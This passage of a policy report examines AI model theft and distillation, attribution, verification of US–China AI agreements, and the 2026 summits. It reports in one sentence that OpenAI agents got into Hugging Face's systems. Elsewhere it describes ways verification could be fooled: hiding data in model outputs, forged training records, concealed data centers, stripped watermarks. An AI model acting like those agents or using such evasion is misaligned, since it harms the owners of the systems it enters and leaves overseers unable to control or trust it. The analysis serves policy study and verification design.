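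Investigators are left with circumstantial evidence, such as a rival suddenly showing the same improvement. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a rival stole a method, and the method then appears in the rival's next model. If a thief would certainly use the method, and an honest rival would have had a 40% chance of discovering it on its own by then, the chance of theft rises only to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 22%. This evidence becomes weaker as more researchers work on the same problem.

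Proof is even rarer when secrets spread through hiring. A researcher may lawfully change employers and use general skills learned in the old job, and investigators cannot easily separate those skills from a secret the researcher remembers. Prosecutors could convict Linwei Ding of theft because he had copied files, but they would have had much less evidence against an engineer who had memorized the important points.

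Word-for-word copying is easier to recognize than a borrowed idea, as the notice in Huawei's code shows. A company could plant a harmless oddity in each copy of an internal document and watch for it elsewhere, much as mapmakers have drawn streets that do not exist. But this works only if the thief copies the oddity and lets outsiders see the result.

### Linking accounts to a distiller

A company can usually spot a distillation campaign before it knows who is behind it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for personal subscriptions that produce as much traffic as a large business. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts operating in sync, with identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Such signs show that someone is coordinating the accounts.

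To name the company behind the accounts, investigators need evidence that links them to it, such as an account belonging to a known employee. Resellers make this harder. One network that Anthropic discovered ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If Anthropic sees only the reseller, it may know that someone is distilling Claude without knowing who receives the answers. Other companies whose services the same distiller has used can help by sharing evidence.

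Researchers have also tried marking a model's answers. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model chooses words from one half slightly more often. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 words from that half, and the chance of it containing 130 or more is below one in 10,000. Another model trained on many marked answers can pick up the same pattern, so the original model's owner may be able to find the mark in the new model's writing.

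*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* found that a student model can inherit its teacher's watermark, but that a determined distiller can remove it while keeping most of what the student learned. Yoon and colleagues, who had their own method to promote, point out that rewording the text or training the model a little further can erase a watermark. They also warn that someone can imitate a company's watermark to frame an innocent developer, a problem that matters more for an accusation between states.

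Even a genuine mark shows only that marked answers were in the training data. The developer might have bought them from a legitimate customer or collected them from public websites. The American agencies recommend quietly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive to make them less useful. A company could also give each suspicious group of accounts its own mark. If one of those marks turned up in a Chinese model, it would be better evidence than a mark that every customer receives, because it would connect the model to a particular campaign.

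### From a company to a government

Anthropic traced the campaigns it identified to companies, not to the Chinese state. The three agencies added only that Beijing was "likely" aware of such campaigns. American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80%. If the three agencies used the word that way, there is a substantial chance that Beijing did not know of a given campaign, even a perfectly documented one.

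The difficulty of attributing a theft to a government depends more on who carries it out than on what they take. When Mandiant traced corporate hacking to Unit 61398 in 2013, it largely established state responsibility, because the unit belonged to the Chinese army. If the thief is a contractor or a company, investigators need evidence that a state agency ordered the theft, paid for it or received what was stolen. CrowdStrike, for instance, could not say who had given the hackers of 2015 their orders. Skilled hackers can also route their work through servers in a third country or use another group's tools.

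A treaty could reduce the burden of proof by requiring each government to investigate any theft that the other traced to its territory, and to answer within a fixed time. The victim would no longer have to prove that the state had ordered the theft, because refusing to investigate would itself be a breach. The 2015 agreement contained a similar duty to answer requests for help, but no penalty for an inadequate answer.

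### What an accuser would have to publish

Washington can impose sanctions based on secret evidence and show that evidence privately to close allies. It would have to publish more to persuade a government that trusts neither side. For stolen weights, a convincing case would include records of the file leaving the company, a test linking a Chinese model to the stolen weights, and evidence that the people who took them worked for the Chinese state. The test's designers would have to disclose its error rates and how many models they tested before finding a match. Someone independent of both governments should be able to repeat the test.

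Making any part of that case public would help future thieves. Server records would show which outbound connections the company monitors and how long it took to notice the theft. Beijing would learn from an intercepted message which of its channels the Americans can read, and would probably stop using them. Distillers would learn from a list of fraudulent accounts to vary their payments and timing, and the list could expose ordinary customers whose requests had passed through the same reseller. To let outsiders repeat a comparison of weights, the company would have to give them access to the file it accuses China of stealing.

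*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests for whether one model derives from another, based on the order in which the original saw its training documents. Models tend to remember later documents better, so if a suspect model's memory follows the same order, it probably derives from the original. A developer who didn't want to disclose its training data could publish only part of the order, such as the sequence of its Wikipedia articles, and let outsiders run the test on that. The tests are expensive because they need either many tokens from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. They could help show where a model came from, but not who took it.

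No similar shortcut exists for evidence about the government's role, which would often come from spies and intercepted messages. Publishing that evidence could make an accusation more believable, but it could also expose those sources and make later thefts harder to trace.

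## Whether checking an AI agreement would expose more secrets

To check whether its rival has trained a forbidden model, a government has to look inside the rival's data centers, where the rival keeps its secrets, whereas a company that suspects a theft can look for evidence on its own network. Fear of theft can therefore block agreements on other subjects, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on models that can design biological weapons. Asia Society warned in 2026 that worries about access and verification could complicate even the two governments' planned talks on AI safety. Joint safety research can also leak secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, but the experts involved can choose what to share, while inspectors need to examine the evidence themselves.

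### Why countries keep inspectors out

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), argues that the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors explains why countries so seldom limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money by doing so. Inspectors must see enough that a cheater would probably get caught, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, and then no agreement is possible.

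Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, five years after the Gulf War, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the agency that guarded him. It had reason to, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An AI company that kept foreign inspectors away from its training records would look equally guilty, even if it were only protecting its methods.

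The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect each other's missile factories. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then decided they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method, in which a sensor at a factory's exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors stood outside a Russian factory for two decades and X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left an American plant in Utah.

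Inspecting AI would expose more secrets than inspecting missiles did. An inspector who saw a missile still didn't have one, but an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, and one who read the training records might remember how it was trained. The United States pressed for inspections in the Cold War because it was already the more open society, but American AI companies currently have more secrets to protect than Chinese ones.

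Suppose, with invented figures, that secretly breaking a limit on training is worth $20 billion to a government and that getting caught would cost it $40 billion. The government will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is above 50%. Counting chips gives a 30% chance of detection and reveals almost nothing. Reading training records gives a 70% chance, but each country expects to lose $15 billion worth of secrets that way, and the agreement is worth only $10 billion to each. The two governments can agree only if someone finds a way to check the records that reveals less, or if cheating becomes less tempting. If cheating were worth only $10 billion, a 25% chance of detection would be enough, so the governments could rely on counting chips.

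### What each method gives away

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a country breaking an AI agreement and sorts them by how much cooperation they need from that country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, adds others and discusses how to combine them. The table ranks the main methods by how much they disclose, from least to most.

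| Method | What it can confirm | What else the other country could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use, customs and bank records | That a large data center exists, and roughly how much computing it does | Little that its spies could not find out anyway |
| Chip counts | How many chips a country has, and where | Locations of data centers |
| Inspection of data centers and chip factories | That the equipment matches the declaration | Layout, suppliers and weak points in security |
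| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether employees know of a violation | Anything an employee reveals beyond the agreed questions |
| Records of training runs | What the chips trained, and how | Training methods and data |
| Access to weights | What a model can do | The model itself |

Infrared cameras can pick up the heat from a data center, and the power entering it gives a rough estimate of how many operations its chips perform. Wasil and colleagues think such estimates may catch only large violations. A country could also hide a data center by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, or putting it inside a power plant.

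In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Future chips might report their positions by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. This would spare both countries the visits and might disclose only a chip's general location, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the report. Baker and colleagues concede that an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

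Interviews need no new technology, and many people work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a few loyal people. Baker and colleagues also expect fewer people to know about any project as AI takes over more of the engineering. It is also hard to limit what an interview reveals, although the two sides can agree on the questions beforehand.

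Only training records and weights show directly what the chips were doing. The records include code, data and intermediate versions of the model, which are most of what an AI company wants to protect. Inspectors with access to the weights could test a model for dangerous abilities and confirm that it is the one the company uses. Tests of whether a model was copied also expose secrets when they compare weights.

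Baker and colleagues also count espionage as a way of checking compliance. A spy who breaks into a laboratory's network to look for a forbidden training run could also copy the model, and the laboratory could not tell which the spy had come for. A no-theft promise would therefore either have to permit some intrusions, which would make thefts easier to excuse, or ban them all, which would deprive both countries of one way to check their other agreements.

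### Confirming a fact without revealing the secret

Human inspectors remember what they see. Lawfare points out that both sides can instead examine a computer program in advance to make sure it passes on only the agreed result. The missile sensor uses the same idea, and several proposals apply it to AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) combines cryptographic commitments with a neutral data center that both countries build and guard.

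To make a commitment, a company runs a file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Nobody can recover the file from the string, but changing a single number in the file would produce a completely different string. If the company gives inspectors the string today and shows the file to a trusted machine next month, the machine can confirm that the company has not altered the file since.

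Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2024. A company declares a data center with 20,000 chips, and inspectors count them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the data center performs about 2.9 × 10^22 an hour. A training run using all the chips would reach the limit in about 350 hours.

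For 100 days, the company saves a record of every hour's work. When the chips are training a model, the record contains the code, the data, and the weights at the start and end of the hour. The company keeps these records, sends the inspectors only a hash of each one, 2,400 in all, and declares the size of each training run.

The inspectors then pick 20 hours at random, and the company takes those records to the neutral data center. A program there recomputes the hashes to confirm that the records are the originals. For each hour, it loads the starting weights, repeats the work, and compares the result with the ending weights, allowing for small rounding differences. With 1,000 chips of the same kind, repeating each hour of work takes 20 hours, so the 20 checks take about 17 days.

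A company that had hidden a forbidden run would have false records for at least 350 of the 2,400 hours, or 14.6%. The chance that 20 random checks would all miss those hours is 0.854^20, or about 4%, so the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of catching the company. They would learn only whether each check passed or failed, which is 20 bits of information. A four-terabyte model contains 32 trillion bits.

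The company might instead give half its chips to the forbidden run for 700 hours and claim that all of them were doing the declared work. But repeating the work declared for one of those hours would take 10 hours instead of 20, and the inspectors would ask what the other chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters to look for the same kind of discrepancy.

Other tricks are harder to catch. A company might forge a record that reproduces correctly even though the work never took place, and researchers have not finished developing tests for such forgeries. Repeating declared work also cannot detect a data center that the company never declared, so someone still has to track the chips. Small violations take many more checks to catch. If one record in a thousand were false, inspectors would have to check 3,200 records to have a 96% chance of finding a false one, according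 to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

The neutral data center could also check a ban on dangerous abilities. One country would supply the model and the other its secret tests. Neither would see the other's material, and only the verdict would leave the building. But the verdict would be only as good as the tests, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is at an early stage.

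### Who would have to trust the equipment

Baker and colleagues propose dividing the work of guarding such a facility. The inspecting country would supply and run the computers so that it could trust the results. The country under inspection would control the building, block radio signals, and search people on their way out so that it could be sure only the results left. But during the checks, the facility would hold readable copies of AI models, which are the companies' most closely guarded assets. Companies already struggle to protect their weights from foreign intelligence services, and this arrangement would put the rival country's engineers in the building. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

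Inspectors must also make sure that the company hashes the work its chips really did. The leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which helps protect weights from thieves and also lets a chip run an agreed program on hidden data and sign the result. Inspectors who rely on it have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, so Beijing would have to trust Nvidia and Washington would have to trust Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that no one can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Researchers have also repeatedly broken such features. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own versions and those of its competitor AMD. They calculate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In decades of arms control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a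 chip design that both could trust.

Separate devices are easier to trust because they can be simple. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together or take samples apart. One proposal, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" or flexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that this hardware could show that a training run had met agreed technical limits without revealing the run's exact size or test scores. Both countries would still have to trust the secure processor.

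Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid even that with a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It hashes whatever passes through and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The company and the inspectors each supply some of its processors, and glass splitters in the cables give each side a copy of what the other's processors send. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Neither side has to trust the other's processors.

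One large gap in the design is that a company could hide the results of forbidden work in the wording of its model's answers, as a thief might do to smuggle out weights. Even if inspectors repeated the answers, about 0.1 bits per token could get through undetected. A data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that all the chips are serving customers and that the company controls every answer. The gap would narrow if computations gave exactly the same result every time, because rounding errors could no longer explain mismatches between the original and repeated answers. DeepSeek has published software that makes its own model's computations exactly repeatable.

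None of these systems is ready for use between hostile governments:

| Method | Who has to trust what | State of development in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing in AI chips | Both countries have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | On the market, and tried in a British government pilot that tested Anthropic's models, but probably breakable by a state |
| FlexHEG processors | Both countries have to trust the processor and its enclosure | Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take less than two years to design and test |
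| Hashing of network traffic | In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each country trusts only its own parts | Some parts are in commercial use, but the complete device exists only as a design |
| Repeating work in a neutral data center | Each country has to trust its own guards to contain the other's people and equipment | Pilots on small numbers of chips, but no neutral data center |

In August 2026, the engineering firm Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot system for repeating computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing was testing verification methods on a few racks while a government-funded team tried to defeat them. The team publishes its results, including failures, and these results should be more informative than the designers' own forecasts.

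Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought separate devices might take only months to build and install. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, and expected that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. These are estimates by people who work on verification, and no one has tested any of the systems on a full-sized data center whose owner wanted to cheat.

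### What chips and power could show on their own

Some agreements may not need any of this equipment. The naval powers of 1922 admitted no inspectors to their shipyards, because battleships took years to build in plain view, where spies and newspapers could count them. The first Soviet-American agreement limiting nuclear missiles relied on satellites rather than inspectors. These were "closed" deals in Coe and Vaynman's terms, meaning that each country could check them without the other's help.

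The naval powers could not limit aircraft in the same way, because factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. AI data centers are big and slow to build, like battleships, and only a few companies make the chips that fill them. But they can also switch from permitted to forbidden work without anyone outside noticing, as the aircraft factories could. Coarse checks could therefore support a ban on data centers above a certain size, or a limit on the number of chips in each country, but not a ban on training a model to find software flaws.

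A limit on chips would also weaken with time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the same chips will do eight times as much after two years. The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit, or treat it as a way to gain time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that would last somewhat longer and still reveal no code. Chips could exchange data freely within groups of perhaps 128, but the cables between groups would carry very little data. That would be enough to answer customers' questions but not to train a large model, which requires far more data to pass between groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables and monitor the chips, but would not need to see the software. The restriction would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, which they are making progress on.

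By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and computing records. Satellites, electricity use and chipmakers' sales records would help them find hidden projects. The article argues that this openness would do little harm, because states can already steal AI companies' secrets.

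That argument is partly right about methods, since intruders with modest resources got into American companies' messages and code in 2026. But a spy who can read some of a company's messages for a few days learns much less than an inspector who can read all of them every day. The argument is even weaker for model weights, because there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a leading American model. AI companies would probably also object to such inspectors, as American negotiators objected to Soviet ones.

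The two governments could begin with chip counts and limits on cables, which expose the least, and add stricter checks as engineers build and test the equipment they require. Some of that work could start before an agreement exists. IFP recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

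## How the theft dispute affected US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold that dialogue in a year when American officials repeatedly accused Chinese companies of stealing AI capabilities. Trump and Xi met three times, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In the three weeks before each meeting, the US government issued a new accusation or restriction. If theft accusations prevented cooperation, at least one of these meetings would probably have gone badly.

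### The April memo and the Beijing summit

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, using proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricks to make the models reveal proprietary information. According to MeriTalk, the administration planned to tell American companies what it knew about the campaigns, help them coordinate their defenses, and explore a "range of measures" against the foreign actors. The memo imposed no penalties, but Axios wrote that the accusation could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing, planned for three weeks later.

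The theft dispute seems to have had little effect on the talks. During the visit, from May 13 to 15, China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The presidents also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024, and they agreed to resume less than a month after the memo. AI Safety in China reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements.

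Diplomacy did affect the penalties, however. In *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, Collins (2026) reported on June 18 that the White House had kept DeepSeek off the Entity List to avoid raising tensions before Trump met Xi. DeepSeek would have been listed for helping China's military and intelligence services rather than for distillation. But Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek of distillation, and a listing would have shown other distillers that Washington was prepared to act.

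### Moonshot, the advisory and the Washington summit

By July 21 the two governments were planning to hold the AI talks in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The next day American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Bessent threatened sanctions. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering retaliating by limiting foreigners' access to Chinese models. Such limits could have hurt many American businesses, since Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the tokens that US companies used on the OpenRouter service.

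Triolo had feared that retaliation could derail the talks and the summit, but neither government pulled out. Two days after the accusation, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the presidents had agreed on AI, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on September 4 that preparations were continuing. On September 8 the American security agencies published their advisory, and the next day China rejected it and promised to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

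Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng still met in New York on September 20. Bessent called the talks "very successful", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The talks covered trade, investment and AI, although Chen's sources had expected them to cover only AI. Nothing suggests that the advisory caused the broader agenda.

The summit, from September 23 to 25, produced two agreements on AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. China included both in its published list of eight outcomes, which CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces. Bessent had said the channel would be for incidents that affect national security, but Berkowitz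 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. It is therefore uncertain whether one government would warn the other if criminals stole a powerful model.

In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to top the summit's agenda. The summit led to no announced agreement on intellectual property. As of mid-September, according to NDTV, the Trump administration had held off on the sanctions threatened over distillation and on related Entity List designations, and it is not known to have imposed any since.

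### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centers. The rule concerned chips rather than theft, but as an actual restriction it was a harder test of the talks than another accusation would have been.

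Bessent had pushed for such action for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Trump's courtship of Xi slowed it down, as did advisers who opposed commercial warfare, and the administration issued the rule only hours before Trump left for Asia. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

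A spying allegation also threatened to strain the meeting. *The New York Times* had reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear". Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that American national security or company secrets had been compromised. Huang resigned a few days before the summit. Bessent planned to raise the matter in his own meetings with Chinese officials, but he said afterward that the two presidents did not discuss it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

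The summit on November 19 was the friendliest of the three. Xi broke nearly five decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport, and hugged him there, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but announced no major breakthrough and did not say when the tariff cuts negotiated in September would begin.

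Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimal limits on AI, according to 張 (2026) in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. Bessent described a firmer understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

### What the official accounts leave out

The official accounts record no commitment on theft or distillation, and do not mention the subject at all:

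| Date | Account | On AI | On trade and other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14 | China's account of the presidents' talks | Nothing | "Balanced and positive" trade results; Taiwan |
| May 15 | Chinese foreign minister's briefing | Nothing | New boards of trade and investment; tariff cuts |
| May 17 | White House fact sheet | Nothing | Rare earths, aircraft, farm goods |
| May 19 | China's foreign ministry | The presidents discussed AI and agreed on a dialogue | Nothing |
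| September 26 | White House fact sheet | Dialogue and incident channel | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way; coal; rare earths |
| September 26 | China's list of outcomes | Dialogue and incident channel | The same tariff cuts; drug cases; two pandas for Atlanta's zoo |
| November 19 | China's account of the Shenzhen talks | Guarding against AI risks and keeping AI under human control | Drugs, illegal migration, telephone and online fraud |

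The absence of AI theft from Chinese accounts of the May summit does not prove that the presidents never discussed it. Neither *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, nor the foreign minister's longer account, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, mentions AI. Yet the ministry confirmed a few days later that the two presidents had discussed AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the main Chinese account also does not name rare earths, although the White House listed Chinese commitments on them. Trump also told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi in May, so the theft of AI may have come up too.

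The lack of any announcement is better evidence that China promised nothing. The administration had spent months accusing Chinese companies of theft and would have wanted credit for getting them to stop. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent went on television to describe the understanding on military AI. The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention that understanding. Bessent would probably have announced a Chinese promise about theft just as quickly.

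The Chinese list from September also mentions recent joint drug investigations, in which police arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. Police could cooperate on those cases because both governments consider the conduct a crime, but the governments don't agree that distillation is one.

### Why threats did not produce a promise

In 2015 a threat of sanctions shortly before Xi's visit to Washington helped produce the clause against commercial hacking. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened sanctions two months before a similar visit, but Xi went home without making a public promise about AI theft. American negotiators may never have asked for one. If they did, Beijing had two reasons to refuse that it did not have in 2015.

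One reason was China's control of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles, drones and other high-tech products. According to NDTV, Xi had used them to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs and to defeat a proposed rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Washington "has to tread carefully" because of this power to retaliate, and that American data centers also depend on Chinese components. The other reason was that the threat had become harder to believe, since the White House had already spared DeepSeek to protect relations with Beijing.

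Such doubts raise the chance of detection needed to offset the gain from theft. In the earlier example, with $12 billion in sanctions and $28 billion in cooperation at stake, a 25% chance of detecting and tracing the theft was enough to offset a gain of $10 billion. If Beijing expects Washington to carry out only one in four of its sanctions threats, the sanctions count for only $3 billion, and the required chance rises to 10 ÷ (3 + 28), or about 32%. If Beijing also sees only a 25% chance that Washington would end the cooperation, that loss counts for $7 billion. The total expected loss is then $10 billion even if detection is certain, which is no more than the gain, so the promise fails.

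The survival of the talks in 2026 may weaken a no-theft promise. Each time cooperation continues despite an accusation, Beijing has less reason to fear that a theft would end it. But the accused companies had not broken any agreement between the two governments. Washington might react more strongly to a broken promise, especially one about model weights.

### What kept the talks going

One explanation is that both leaders deliberately kept the dispute out of the negotiations. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump avoided confronting Xi over the AI race at their first two meetings of the year and left Bessent to take the harder line. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. Similarly, China's commerce ministry answered the accusations and threatened to retaliate, while its foreign ministry kept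 talking about cooperation. On September 27, less than three weeks after the advisory, a social media account run by Chinese state television wrote that the two countries had to fight side by side against the misuse of AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*.

But Washington did not keep the theft dispute entirely separate from the talks. It held back penalties and delayed its rule on overseas chips for the sake of good relations. The dispute did little harm to the talks partly because of this restraint.

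Some analysts argue that such accusations still keep cooperation shallow. Triolo wrote that publicly describing China's progress as dependent on "illicit extraction" would make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told reporters in September that China has always wanted mutual political trust before a dialogue on sensitive technical issues. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the Los Angeles Times found that the talks had produced few tangible results.

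Trump wanted so little from the talks, however, that they would have been modest even if no Chinese company had ever distilled an American model. Before the September summit he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, and afterward he said he did not want to integrate the two countries' AI programs, because the United States wanted to keep its technological advantage. On the day of the Shenzhen summit he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Geneva talks of May 2024 were also shallow, and they took place before the current accusations.

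Jiang cites export controls and the Entity List as examples of obstacles, both of which Beijing resented long before the dispute over distillation. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has suggested that Washington consider loosening its export controls in exchange for an agreement on AI safety. Such a bargain would go well beyond anything the two governments achieved in 2026, but American officials say the controls are not open to negotiation. Their refusal limited the talks more clearly than the theft accusations did. If distrust over theft also affected the talks, it most likely affected what experts were willing to tell each other in private, and neither government has published an account of those conversations.

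Trade explains more of the restraint on both sides. In October 2025 the two countries had agreed on a truce in which China kept exporting rare earths and Washington reduced its tariffs. The truce was due to expire in November 2026, and during the Washington summit they extended it to January 10. Sanctions on Moonshot or DeepSeek could have ended it, so Washington had a strong reason to limit itself to accusations. Beijing also had a reason to stay calm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Chinese officials saw Trump as their best hope of stopping further chip controls, because they knew his advisers disagreed about the controls. These incentives also explain why both leaders kept the theft dispute out of their meetings.

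Trade made Trump cautious toward China for most of 2026. The main exception was the November chip rule, which Washington issued three days before a summit, at some risk to the truce. Even that rule had been delayed for months, and it came out only after the Nvidia scandal had strengthened the officials who favored it. Trump told reporters that the choice was between not insulting China and going "down and dirty".

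The talks faced only the milder forms of the dispute in 2026. Washington accused and threatened distillers but is not known to have penalized them, so it is unclear whether the talks would survive sanctions. The accusations concerned distillation, a much less serious charge than stealing weights. The same two presidents attended every summit, and each had a truce to protect and another meeting to look forward to. With other leaders, or without China's hold on rare earths, the same accusations might have done more damage.

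Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce expires a few weeks later, just after a new Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls. If Congress also revives the model theft act, Washington may have to decide whether to penalize distillers when it no longer has a truce to protect.

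## Whether better-protected secrets would make a slowdown easier

Sanctions on distillers could end the US trade truce with China, so Washington would need a strong reason to impose them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered one in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he wrote that a country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly because, since about the summer, AI has been doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems also alarmed him, because a more capable group with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

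Amodei would like China to slow down too, but he doesn't count on it. If China doesn't, he argues, American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, his essay supports limits on chip sales, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

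With a lead of seven months, American companies could stop for seven months, or work at half speed for 14, before Chinese developers caught up. Either would gain them seven months, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. Chhabra, his head of national security, puts the lead at six to nine months and thinks it might be about 18 without distillation, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers had no American work to follow. Either of these longer leads would allow a delay of one year but not two.

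Amodei's later proposal would use up less of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he rejects a pause and outlines a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. One such wait fits easily within the present lead of seven months, but three 90-day waits would use it up if Chinese developers kept going.

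### Whether any lead would feel large enough
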